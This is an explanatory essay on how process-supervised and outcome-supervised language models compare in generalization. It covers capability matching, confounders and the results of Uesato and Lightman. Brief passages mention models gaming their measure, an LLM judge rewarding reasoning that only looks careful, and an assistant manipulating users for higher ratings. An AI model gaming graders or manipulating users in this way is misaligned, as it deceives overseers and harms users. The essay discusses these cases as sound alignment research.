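# Matching capability between process-supervised and outcome-supervised models before comparing how they generalize

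## What do process and outcome supervision mean, and what is generalization here?

Large language models answer many mathematical and logical questions by writing out reasoning steps before the final answer. Developers can train models to reason better in two ways. Process supervision trains a model on judgements or demonstrations of individual reasoning steps, while outcome supervision trains it only on whether the final result is correct.

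Some researchers expect process supervision to produce models that generalize better, meaning roughly that they do better on problems unlike those in training. This is hard to test because step labels carry more information than final-answer labels, so they often make a model more capable too. The models being compared may also differ in how much data and computing power they used. If the process-supervised model then does better on unfamiliar problems, the type of supervision is only one of several possible explanations. One remedy is capability matching, which means comparing models only where they score equally well on a chosen measure of performance on familiar problems.

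### One problem, two sets of labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind comparison on grade-school mathematics, includes a model's solution that shows the difference between process and outcome supervision. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly multiplies three by two to get six masks a day. Its second step includes the nonsensical claim that there are "2 days in a day", but it still multiplies six by two and gets the correct answer, 12.

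In outcome supervision, a grader compares 12 with the reference answer and marks the solution correct. For process labels, Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake. All steps before it count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. These rules give the following labels.

| Part of the solution | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
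| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | correct | correct |
| "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | correct | incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

The labels in the outcome column are all the same because the final answer determines all of them. The last line fails in the process column, even though 12 is correct, because a process label depends on whether all the steps so far are sound.

This is a mild case that could be explained by clumsy wording, since the arithmetic is what a careful pupil would have done. But a model that had merely learned to multiply whatever numbers appear in a question would have received the same outcome label, and that habit fails when a problem includes an irrelevant number.

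### Where the supervision enters

Researchers apply such labels at three different places, and a result from one place need not hold at another.

Some use them to train a reward model, which scores solutions, rather than the policy, which writes them. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final-result labels to score a whole solution. A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels to score each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a comparison at OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiplied the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. If a PRM gave Tyrion's first step 0.95 and his second 0.10, the two steps would score 0.095 together, while an ORM might give the whole solution 0.9. The scores are then used for best-of-N selection, which means sampling N solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues kept the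 policy fixed and used "supervision" to mean only the training of the reward model. Their result therefore concerns how well a model recognizes good solutions, not how well it writes them.

In reinforcement learning, supervision changes the policy itself. The policy produces rollouts (solutions sampled during training), and training makes high-reward rollouts more likely. Under a pure outcome reward, a rollout earns credit only if its final answer is correct. For the process version, Uesato and colleagues had the policy propose 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one a PRM scored highest, continued from there to the end of the solution, and trained the policy to imitate the result.

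The remaining place is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given solutions token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Uesato and colleagues treat SFT on human-written solutions as process supervision, because each written step is a demonstration. It requires hundreds of tokens of labelling per question, compared with one to four for a final answer alone. The classification is less clear when a model writes the solutions and the developer keeps only those with the right answer, because the model then learns to imitate steps that were selected only by their outcome. Lightman and colleagues prepared their policy this way to teach it a step-by-step format.

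The type of label also does not by itself determine what a model learns. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an information-theoretic argument for this. Suppose training rewards a model only for correctly predicting whether a solution succeeds, and success depends tightly on whether the steps are valid. If the model's verdicts are reliable, the reasoning it writes before them must contain information about the steps, even though nobody labelled them. The argument does not hold when success depends only loosely on the steps. In mathematics the dependence is usually tight, so process and outcome supervision may teach more similar things there than their names suggest.

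Most reinforcement learning for reasoning relies solely on outcome-level rewards, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026). In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki traces the company's reasoning models to 2023 results that promised to let pretrained models "form their own chains of thought". OpenAI also uses monitors to look for mistakes and unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) it reports testing during training how reliably they can do this. Such monitoring oversees a model's steps without necessarily training the model on them.

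### The safety claim and its rival

In *The spectrum* (2022), an essay for the research organization Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun make the safety case for process supervision, which they call "safety by construction". Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, for example, because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. People trust such a result because of the reasoning behind it, they write, and "not because we've observed final results for very similar tasks". When people select a method only for its success, they have no comparable reason to trust it outside the conditions in which they measured that success. The method may also have succeeded by gaming the measure, since the available measures do not fully separate "things seem good" from "things are good".

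Read as a prediction about generalization, the claim is that methods humans endorse should behave more predictably in new situations than methods selected only for success. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) makes a similar point, listing as an alignment benefit that process supervision leads to a chain of thought "endorsed by humans".

However, researchers have tried to test Ought's argument on models that differ from the systems it describes. Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind systems of separate components, each with a role that people understand on its own. They concede that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training gives each layer whatever weights make the whole network work. A single network trained on step labels learns to write steps that people approve of, but Uesato and colleagues warn that written reasoning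 need not represent a model's internal reasoning. So the claim that step labels make a language model's behaviour predictable extrapolates from the original argument and needs its own evidence.

Vendrov doubts that process-based systems stay easier to understand as they grow more complex. He thinks that if he knew which outcome a machine-learning system was optimized for, and in which environment, he could predict its failures better than those of an equally good hand-written program of several thousand lines. His comparison is least useful when the environment changes, which is the case at issue here, but it does show that human-written systems aren't necessarily predictable. The Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on process based supervision* sees no particular reason to expect the hoped-for safety, especially as AI becomes more powerful, and asks for a plan to achieve it rather than relying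 on hope.

A rival explanation, which doesn't involve human endorsement, is that a more capable model may generalize better however its developers trained it. A model that understands fractions better will make fewer mistakes on an unfamiliar fraction problem, whether that understanding came from step labels, final answers or the model's size. When Uesato and colleagues tested their models on pre-algebra problems from another collection, all of them missed between 60 and 70 per cent, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision. A much larger model from another group missed only 29 per cent of a slightly wider set. These results fit the rival explanation but don't prove it, because the larger model had also trained on more mathematics.

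### Three meanings of "generalizes better"

In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct final answers on held-out problems of the kind used in training. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the share on other kinds of problems. "Generalizes better" most simply means higher out-of-distribution accuracy. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025) uses the phrase in roughly this way, citing as evidence of "stronger generalization" that models with supervised reasoning score competitively on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution tasks. A model that had simply become better at everything would produce the same pattern.

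Others mean a smaller drop from in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, and the two meanings can rank the same models differently. Suppose a process-supervised model scores 90 per cent on familiar problems and 60 on unfamiliar ones, and an outcome-supervised model scores 70 and 55. The process-supervised model has the higher out-of-distribution accuracy by five points, but its accuracy drops by 30 points while the other's drops by 15. The size of the drop can mislead on its own, since a model that guesses at random does equally badly on both kinds of problem and has no drop. Effective robustness corrects for this by fitting a trend across many models and measuring how far a model's out-of-distribution accuracy is above what the trend predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. If models that score 90 on familiar problems typically score 63 on unfamiliar ones, the process-supervised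 model in the example is three points below the trend.

Neither of these measures covers the reasoning. In a third sense, a model generalizes better if it reasons soundly, or behaves as its developers intended, on new problems. For mathematics, a usable measure is trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. Tyrion's masks would count towards it. Uesato and colleagues restrict it to correct answers because checking the final answer misses these errors. This restriction makes models of different capability harder to compare, because a stronger model solves harder problems and its trace error is therefore measured on a harder set.

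Soundness is also harder to measure than whether an answer is correct. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) uses other language models to judge the quality of reasoning, which it reports separately from accuracy. In one experiment, a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the reasoning during training, and its scores served as a process reward. The resulting model often wrote informal, self-questioning text, and the researchers suspect that the judge rewarded reasoning for looking careful more than for making true intermediate claims. A model trained with process supervision can therefore still learn to score well without reasoning soundly.

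The safety claim is about the third meaning. In mathematics, accuracy follows soundness fairly closely, because a bad step usually spoils the answer. Uesato and colleagues expect the two to diverge in other settings. For instance, an assistant may earn higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. High accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics is therefore rather weak evidence that a model will behave as intended in such a setting.

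### Total and direct effects

Suppose someone wants to know whether cycling to work improves sleep, and finds that cyclists sleep better than drivers. Cyclists may also be younger, and young people may sleep better anyway. Age would then be a confounder, because it differs between the two groups and affects sleep but isn't caused by cycling. Cycling also makes people fitter, and fitter people may sleep better. If so, fitness is a mediator, meaning that cycling improves sleep partly by making people fitter.

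The total effect of cycling on sleep is the whole change that follows when a driver switches to a bicycle, including any part caused by changes in fitness. The direct effect is the change that would follow if fitness stayed fixed, which might happen because cyclists get more daylight. A fair comparison removes the influence of age when estimating either effect, but removes the influence of fitness only when estimating the direct effect.

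For language models, the type of supervision corresponds to cycling and capability corresponds to fitness. Age can correspond to the starting model or to a difference in training data unrelated to the kind of label. Lightman and colleagues noted "confounding factors" of this sort in their large-scale comparison, where the two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions.

A developer choosing between the methods needs the total effect, which shows which method gives the better model for a given labelling budget (the human or machine effort available for labels, counted in labels, hours or money). For this choice, an improvement that comes entirely through capability is as useful as any other. The safety claim depends on the direct effect, because the claim is that human endorsement of the steps adds something capability alone would not. If the advantage comes entirely through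 capability, a developer could get it just as well from a larger model or more training on final answers, and it would disappear once outcome-supervised models became equally capable.

The two effects can even have opposite signs. Suppose process supervision adds four points of out-of-distribution accuracy at fixed capability but also makes the model less capable, which lowers that accuracy by six points. If the effects simply add, the total is a loss of two points, and a developer who looks only at finished models would reject a method for which the safety claim is true. It is just as easy to make the reverse error and mistake a gain from greater capability for a benefit of human endorsement.

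Capability matching tries to isolate the direct effect, but it can fail, as the cyclist example shows. A driver who is as fit as a regular cyclist probably got fit in some other way, such as running in the evenings, and the running may affect sleep too. Similarly, an outcome-supervised model that equals a process-supervised one on familiar problems may have got there through more data, longer training or a stronger starting model, and any of these can change how it handles unfamiliar problems.

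## What else changes when steps are labelled?

A developer who replaces final-answer checks with step labels usually changes other things too. Step labels cost more, so the developer usually buys fewer of them and chooses more carefully which solutions to label. The labels also come from people or another model, whose mistakes differ from those of an automatic answer check. Some of these differences distort a comparison between the two types of label, while others are part of the effect of the label type itself.

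### Confounders and mediators

*Common mistakes in biostatistics*, a guide to errors in medical research, warns that telling a confounder from a mediator isn't always easy and depends on knowing the mechanism. With supervision, a difference is a mediator if it would still appear when the only decision the developer changed was the type of label.

| What changes | Usual role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
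| Information per solution | Mediator | A step label locates the error; a final-answer label cannot |
| Number of solutions | Confounder | The developer could buy more or fewer labels of either type |
| Selection of solutions | Confounder | Both types of label can go on the same solutions |
| Label errors | Some of each | Some errors come with the type of label, others with the labeller |
| Starting weights | Confounder | The developer chooses them before any labelling |
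| Training steps | Confounder | The developer sets them separately |
| Final capability | Mediator | Better labels can make the model more capable |

The table assumes the developer can pay for as many labels of either type as the experiment needs. On a fixed labelling budget, step labels cover fewer solutions than outcome labels. The label type then causes the difference in the number of solutions, which makes that number a mediator.

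Labelling steps can also reduce the amount of training data for reasons unrelated to money. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained some reward models to write out a check of a solution before giving a verdict. They kept a written check as training data only if it matched the known labels, which meant getting one verdict right for an outcome model and every verdict up to the first error for a process model. Across 14 subject areas, this left 171,780 checks for the outcome version and 94,156 for the process version. Because the label type caused this difference, equalizing the sets afterwards would remove part of the label type's effect under that procedure.

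In a causal diagram, each arrow stands for an influence. The type of supervision affects the content of the labels, meaning the information they carry and the errors typical of that type. The labels affect capability, which in turn affects out-of-distribution accuracy. They also affect out-of-distribution accuracy directly, without passing through capability, and the safety claim depends on this direct effect. The developer's plan for each training run is a separate starting point that determines the type of supervision. It also determines the number and selection of solutions, the starting weights and the training steps, all of which affect capability and out-of-distribution accuracy. Capability has an arrow to in-distribution accuracy, which is a measurement of it.

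A researcher estimating the total effect has to block the paths that start from the developer's plan, without holding capability fixed. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* how far an estimate can go wrong when a researcher mistakenly adjusts for a mediator. They simulated data in which higher education raised women's risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Educated women smoked less, which lowered their risk. Adjusting for smoking removed that benefit and produced an estimate of 13 points. In other cases, the same mistake shrinks an effect or reverses its sign.

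Matching counts as adjustment in this scheme. Capability is a mediator that affects in-distribution accuracy, so matching on accuracy blocks part of the path through capability. A comparison at equal in-distribution accuracy therefore doesn't estimate the total effect of supervision type on generalization, and it may hold capability only partly fixed.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Label errors are the hardest of these differences to classify. An automatic check is rarely wrong about the final answer, but outcome supervision uses its result to label the whole solution. Flawed solutions with correct final answers, such as the one about Tyrion's masks, therefore count as correct. These false positives are a kind of label noise and become more common as problems get harder.

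Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, measured how often solutions with a correct final answer contain a wrong step. They asked experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to mark the earliest error in solutions from twelve open models. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5 per cent of the correct-answer solutions for GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8 per cent for MATH (harder, competition-style problems), and 32.2 and 51.8 per cent for two sets of olympiad-level problems. The rate rose with difficulty for every model. An outcome-supervised model may therefore receive its least accurate labels on the problems where it has most to learn.

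These percentages describe only the solutions on which experts agreed. Zheng and colleagues had up to five experts label each solution, and discarded about 30 per cent because no three experts agreed on where the first error was. The true rates among the discarded solutions could be higher or lower.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on combining process and outcome rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B produces false positives, meaning correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, at a rate of 26.28 per cent, as judged by the language model Claude. The paper also tries to filter them out by discarding the half of the correct responses that a process reward model (PRM) rates lowest. This removes 65.88 per cent of the false positives. Discarding half at random would remove about 50 per cent, so the PRM's scores identify false positives better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

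Some false positives probably do more harm than others. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts those of a small outcome-trained model into four kinds. Some solutions contain an error that doesn't affect the answer. Others apply a transformation without checking that its conditions hold, or use an unsound method that happens to give the right number. The fourth kind contains the "miracle steps" of the title, where the correct expression suddenly appears after invalid or disconnected steps. In one example, the model wrote x = 1003 with no justification. Rewarding a solution with a harmless error probably teaches the model little that matters later, but rewarding a method that worked by coincidence is worse because the method will fail when the numbers change.

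Step labels contain errors too. Uesato and colleagues removed about 20 per cent of their human-labelled data because some annotators agreed too little with others and some problems were ambiguous. This left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

Machine-made step labels can reject sound reasoning, the opposite of the error that answer checks make. *LeanPRM* (2026) produces labels by translating the steps of a proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. In an audit of 100 proofs, another language model, Claude Opus 5, acted as judge. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled "correct", but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled "incorrect". Often the mathematics was fine and the translation into Lean had failed. The LeanPRM team then removed proofs whose first failure came from the translation, but the filter was imperfect. In a sample of 30 steps classed as mathematical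 errors, the judge considered 13 sound.

The source of the step labels can change which model looks best, and the ranking can depend on the test. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares PRMs trained on human labels, on a language model's judgements and on Monte Carlo estimates. The Monte Carlo method continues a solution many times from a given step and counts how often the continuations reach the correct answer, so its step labels come from outcomes. The PRM trained on human labels did worst at best-of-8 selection, with an average of 64.9 per cent, but best at finding the first error on ProcessBench, with an average score of 56.5. It also had the least training data.

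In mathematics, where Lee and colleagues used human step labels, their standard PRM outperformed the matching ORM. Across the 14 subject areas, where a language model supplied the step labels, the two performed about equally well. The subject and the labeller changed together, so we can't tell from these results alone which caused the difference. However, the standard PRM was particularly sensitive to artificial noise that Lee and colleagues added to the mathematics labels, so poor step labels may have hidden an advantage of process supervision in the other subjects.

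False positives are inherent to answer checks, so in the causal diagram they belong on the path from supervision to capability. Errors from careless annotators and failed translations belong to the developer's plan, because a better labeller could avoid them. Measuring how much of a PRM's advantage comes from cleaner labels requires varying label quality while keeping the label type the same. Lightman and colleagues did this in 2023, but only in the smaller of their two comparisons.

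### The large-scale comparison

For the larger comparison, Lightman and colleagues started both reward models from the same weights, those of GPT-4 after additional training on mathematical text. The data they then used to train the two reward models differed in almost every respect.

The team trained the PRM on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. They chose most of these solutions by active learning, using the current model to pick the examples it should learn most from. In each of ten rounds, the generator wrote many solutions and the PRM, retrained between rounds, ranked them. Labellers then received the highest-ranked solutions with a wrong final answer, which are informative because the PRM must have scored at least one of their steps wrongly. Because of this selection, only 14.2 per cent of the labelled solutions ended in a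 correct answer, although 73.1 per cent of the labelled steps were correct.

Lightman and colleagues trained the ORM on 100 solutions per problem, sampled uniformly from the generator. This training set did not overlap with PRM800K and was roughly ten times as large. They did not train the ORM on PRM800K alone because most of its solutions reach wrong answers. Mixing PRM800K with uniform samples did not improve the ORM. They describe each training set as their best attempt to advance that form of supervision, and acknowledge that the two are "not directly comparable".

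The PRM and ORM also differed in two smaller ways. The PRM trained for two epochs (passes through its data), while the ORM trained for one. The people who labelled steps could see the correct final answer, though not a worked solution, so the PRM's labels drew on outcome information as well as on judgements of the steps.

The ORM was trained on more solutions, but the PRM's were chosen by active learning. A separate experiment with smaller models estimated that this selection made each labelled solution as useful as about 2.6 uniformly chosen ones. At that rate, PRM800K would be equivalent to about 195,000 uniformly chosen solutions, still far fewer than the ORM had, so selection probably did not give the PRM more useful data overall. But the estimate may not carry over to the large models, because the researchers retrained the PRM that selected solutions throughout data collection. When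 they tried such retraining at small scale, it was unstable and brought no improvement.

The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 held-out MATH problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. In a July 2023 talk published by OpenAI, Lightman gave 72.4 per cent for the ORM and 69.6 per cent for majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no reward model. So the PRM was already 5.8 points ahead of the ORM on familiar problems.

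### The same solutions with three kinds of label

Lightman and colleagues ran the smaller comparison to remove the differences in data. They used models pretrained with about 200 times less computing power, and replaced the human labellers with the large PRM. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. The team then trained three series of reward models on identical solutions but with different labels:

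- step labels from the large PRM
- whole-solution labels from the large PRM
- whole-solution labels from a final-answer check.

The researchers labelled a step incorrect if the large PRM gave it more than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. They call the threshold arbitrary, but chose one below 50 per cent because the PRM slightly overestimated the chance that a step was correct. A whole solution counted as correct only if every step passed. Oddly, this rule can pass a solution whose step scores have a much lower product than those of a solution it fails. For example, a ten-step solution with a 19 per cent chance of error at each step passes with a product of about 12 per cent, while a solution with one step at 21 per cent and no doubt about the rest fails with a product of 79 per cent.

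The step labels stopped at the first incorrect step, as the human labels had. For a correct solution, step labels and a whole-solution label give the same information, that every step is correct. For an incorrect solution, both show that there is a mistake, but only the step labels show where the first one is. Labelling beyond the first mistake would have given process supervision a further advantage, and it is often unclear what the later labels should be. If a solution wrongly finds that x = 2 and then does valid algebra with it, the later steps are valid reasoning but rely on a false value.

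The middle series, with whole-solution labels from the large PRM, separates label quality from label type. Suppose the large PRM detects the nonsensical "2 days in a day" in the solution about Tyrion's masks. The final-answer check still marks the solution correct, but the PRM's whole-solution label marks it incorrect, and its step labels mark the first step correct and the second incorrect. Replacing the answer check with the PRM's whole-solution label changes the source and standard of the labels, but the reward model still gets one label per solution. Replacing that label with step labels keeps the same source and changes only how much of the PRM's judgement the reward model gets.

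Both changes helped. When selecting from 500 solutions, the reward models trained on step labels did better than both kinds of ORM at every amount of training data. With 200 training solutions per problem, the ORM trained on the large PRM's labels was "noticeably more effective" than the one trained on answer checks. Lightman and colleagues show the sizes of these gaps only as curves, averaged over three training runs. In his talk, Lightman attributed part of the difference between the PRM and the ordinary ORM to false positives and the rest to the denser feedback of step labels. He thought that a lot more data might close the part due to denser feedback.

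The middle series may not count as outcome supervision, because its labels come from a model that learned from human step labels and depend on the reasoning as well as the answer. Lightman and colleagues still consider it the more relevant baseline, because they think false positives are a bigger problem in MATH than in some other domains. They acknowledge that final-answer checks are more explicitly outcome-based, and leave the choice of baseline to the reader.

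*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, uses "supervision" for the kind of data a learner receives, and "ORM" and "PRM" for ways of building a reward model, which need not match the data. It defines an outcome label as the sum of the true rewards for the individual steps, so the label depends on the quality of every step. The labels in the middle series resemble this because they also summarize judgements of steps, whereas a final-answer check can accept a solution with a bad step. Results about outcome supervision in this sense may therefore overstate how well training on answer checks works.

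The middle series doesn't perfectly separate label quality from label type. Suppose the large PRM wrongly rejects 2 per cent of sound steps. A sound ten-step solution then has an 18 per cent chance of being labelled "incorrect", and the ORM learns to give a low score at every token in it. With step labels, the same mistake produces one wrong label, and the steps before it keep their correct labels. The large PRM can therefore label whole solutions less accurately than steps, and part of the remaining gap may come from this difference rather than from the value of knowing where an error is.

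Training length may also have differed. Lightman and colleagues' appendices list two epochs for all PRMs and one for ORMs, with no exception for the small models, although they write that the three series differ only in the kind of supervision. They also report that the second epoch improved PRMs on smaller datasets. If the small models followed this rule, some of the gap comes from extra training, and a comparison at equal compute would have to remove that part.

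### The out-of-distribution test

To test generalization, Lightman and colleagues used questions from the AMC mathematics competitions and from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take in subjects such as chemistry. The exams appeared after the team had compiled the pretraining data, so the models could not have memorized them. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

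| Test | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM | PRM's lead over ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% | 17.8 points |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% | 11.1 points |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% | 8.9 points |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% | 4.1 points |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% | 9.1 points |

The paper's text gives the number of questions as 224, but the table's rows add up to 234. The larger number is probably right, because averaging the PRM's four scores, weighted by the listed numbers of questions, gives its overall score of 72.9 per cent.

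The PRM's 9.1-point lead is the paper's most direct evidence that process supervision generalizes better. However, Lightman and colleagues ran this test only on the large models, and the PRM and ORM were trained on different solutions, chosen in different ways. The PRM was also already better on MATH. A reward model that is better at recognizing correct mathematics would be expected to do better on AP Calculus too, whatever kind of labels it was trained on. The table therefore shows that the PRM's advantage persists on new questions, but not that step labels improve generalization beyond making the reward model more capable.

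The PRM's lead of 9.1 points is larger than its 5.8-point lead on MATH, but this is weak evidence of an additional benefit on unfamiliar problems. The two leads aren't directly comparable, because the MATH figures come from a choice among 1,860 solutions instead of 100, and the PRM's lead on MATH grew with the number of solutions. The test is also small. A lead of 9.1 points corresponds to about 21 questions, and if the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be about four points. The extra 3.3 points are within that uncertainty. The comparison also doesn't account for what a fitted trend would predict for a reward model as good as the PRM.

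The results for the separate exams are more suggestive. The ORM beat majority voting on MATH and on the AMC questions, which resemble MATH most closely, but did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams. The PRM beat majority voting on all four exams. Perhaps the ORM had learned signs of a correct solution that work for competition problems but mislead elsewhere. This could be because step labels teach something more general, as hoped, but it could equally be because the two models were trained on different solutions, since active learning had shown the PRM many convincing mistakes that uniform sampling would rarely include.

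### How far the small comparison supports the large one

Lightman and colleagues argue from the small comparison that the large PRM's advantage does not come only from unequal data. When the training solutions were identical, step labels still gave better results at every amount of data, even though the test counted only final answers, which the ordinary ORM had been trained on. The curves may also explain why Uesato and colleagues found similar final-answer results for the two kinds of supervision. A small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the advantage of step labels appears when both have plenty of data.

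This is good evidence about the total effect on familiar problems, at least for reward models. It supports much of OpenAI's claim, made when it announced the work, that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method, and here the method that OpenAI considers safer also performed better. For that claim, it doesn't matter whether the gain came through capability.

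The safety claim about generalization needs different evidence, which the small comparison does not provide. All its results come from MATH problems, so they don't show how the three series would have ranked on the AP exams. The series with step labels also ended up more accurate than the others, as one would expect if capability is a mediator. Even if the team had tested the small models on the AP questions, a better score for that series would not have shown whether the step labels or the greater accuracy caused it.

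## What happens at equal in-distribution accuracy?

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues came close to matching capability without planning to. Several of their process- and outcome-supervised models had almost the same error rate on grade-school mathematics. The team also measured how sound the models' reasoning was and how well they did on a different kind of problem.

### An unplanned match

All the models came from the same base language model, which had 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Uesato and colleagues trained them on 7,118 GSM8K problems and tested them on 1,319 others. Four of the training methods matter here:

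- **SFT.** The base model learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Training stopped after 70 steps, slightly more than two passes through the data, when the error on validation problems began to rise.
- **Final-answer RL.** The base model saw five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each problem. It then learned to imitate those with the correct final answer, and the cycle repeated. Apart from the five examples, this method used no human-written steps.
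- **RL against an ORM.** The SFT model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned to imitate the one that an ORM scored highest.
- **RL against a PRM.** This also started from the SFT model, but a PRM chose each solution one step at a time.

The PRM's 9,856 step labels came from annotators who had passed a qualification test. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed. The annotators labelled three solutions per problem, and only for problems where the SFT model's most common answer was wrong.

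In testing, each model generated 96 solutions per problem. For majority voting, the team found the most common final answer and kept a random solution that reached it. For reranking, they weighted the votes by a reward model's scores and used those scores to choose which solution to keep.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer RL | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
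| SFT | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| SFT, then RL against an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| SFT, then RL against a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

With majority voting, the final-answer error of SFT on human-written steps and final-answer RL differed by only 1.2 points. That is about 16 problems, and less than the standard error of the difference, which is about 1.6 points. But 19.8 per cent of the RL model's correct answers contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4 per cent of the SFT model's.

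The size of this difference depends on what counts as an error. Two raters judged 200 solutions with correct answers from each model. They agreed on 87 per cent of solutions, but most solutions were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. The lower end of each range in the table counts only errors that both raters saw, which gives a gap of 3.1 points, little more than one standard error. Counting errors that either rater saw gives a gap of 13.7 points, about three standard errors. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The two models may also have answered different problems correctly.

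By contrast, the two models trained by RL against a reward model are level on both measures, perhaps partly because an ORM can learn to imitate step labels in mathematics.

Uesato and colleagues also let models decline to answer the 30 per cent of problems on which the reward model was least confident. This cut final-answer error about fivefold for the SFT model, but only about threefold for the final-answer RL model. They suggest that a reward model can judge its confidence better when correct answers usually come with correct steps, though they say this needs further investigation. If they are right, sounder reasoning has a practical benefit that accuracy doesn't measure.

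### The transfer test

All these results are for in-distribution problems. For the out-of-distribution test, the team used 633 of the 871 pre-algebra problems in MATH, leaving out those with diagrams.

| Training and selection | GSM8K error | Pre-algebra error |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer RL, majority vote | 23.5% | 65.7% |
| SFT, majority vote | 22.3% | 67.6% |
| SFT, ORM reranking | 14.8% | 65.4% |
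| SFT, PRM reranking | 14.1% | 67.7% |
| SFT, then final-answer RL, majority vote | 20.2% | 63.3% |
| SFT, then RL against an ORM, majority vote | 17.8% | 63.2% |

Two pairs of models in the table are nearly matched on GSM8K, and in both, the model with more outcome supervision did slightly better on pre-algebra. Final-answer RL's error rate was 1.9 points lower than SFT's (about 12 problems), and ORM reranking's was 2.3 points lower than PRM reranking's (about 15 problems).

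With an error rate near 66 per cent, the standard error of one model's score is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 633), or about 1.9 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, or about 2.7 points, so both gaps are smaller than one standard error. A 95 per cent interval for the gap between SFT and final-answer RL runs from about 7 points in favour of outcome supervision to about 3 points in favour of process supervision. The results don't establish an effect in either direction, but they don't rule out one large enough to matter.

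All the models answered the same problems, so a paired analysis, which counts only the problems that one model solved and the other missed, would be more precise. Even then, a gap of 12 problems would exceed two standard errors only if there were fewer than about 36 such problems among the 633. That would be surprisingly few for two separately trained models that each got about two thirds of the problems wrong.

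The test may also have been poor at detecting any improvement. PRM reranking cut the SFT model's error on GSM8K by eight points but left its error on pre-algebra almost unchanged. Either the PRM had learned to recognize good solutions only for problems like those in GSM8K, or something else limited performance on pre-algebra. The paper's text also gives 64.6 per cent for the model trained by RL against an ORM, while its table gives 63.2 for what appears to be the same test. This discrepancy is almost as large as the gap between SFT and final-answer RL.

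Uesato and colleagues report only final-answer error on pre-algebra. Their matched models differed most clearly in the soundness of their reasoning. The safety claim is about whether such a difference persists on new problems, which the pre-algebra results don't show.

### What the match left unequal

The ORM and the PRM were more alike than their names suggest. Because there were so few step labels, the team started the PRM from the ORM's weights and trained it further at a learning rate 20 times lower. (The learning rate sets how far each training update changes the weights.) The ORM had learned from 96 solutions per problem, whereas the PRM's additional training used 1,560 solutions in total. The PRM was therefore an outcome-trained model with a little process supervision added, and the two would probably behave alike even if step labels had a large effect.

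Several of the outcome-supervised models had also received process supervision, because RL against the ORM started from the SFT model, which had already been trained to imitate thousands of human-written solutions. When RL against an ORM started from the prompted base model instead, the final-answer error was 13.8 per cent and the trace error was 5.5 per cent. These errors are fairly close to those of the models that began with SFT. There are no pre-algebra results for this model or for the policy trained by RL against the PRM, and the PRM result would be the more useful of the two.

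The stopping rules differed too. SFT training stopped based on loss on validation problems, but for each RL method the team ran five rounds and kept the one with the lowest final-answer error on the test set. This makes the RL models look slightly better than they are. If all five rounds had been equally good and their measurement errors independent, the best would have looked about 1.4 points better than its true level. The real bias is probably smaller, because all five rounds were tested on the same problems. Still, it could be about as large as the 1.2-point gap between SFT and final-answer RL, which is small enough that the two look matched.

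### Equal on which measure?

The match between SFT and final-answer RL also depends on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, where a model writes a single solution by taking the most probable token at each step, SFT had 41.1 per cent final-answer error and final-answer RL had 36.4 per cent. The 4.7-point gap is about two and a half standard errors, so the outcome-trained model was clearly more accurate.

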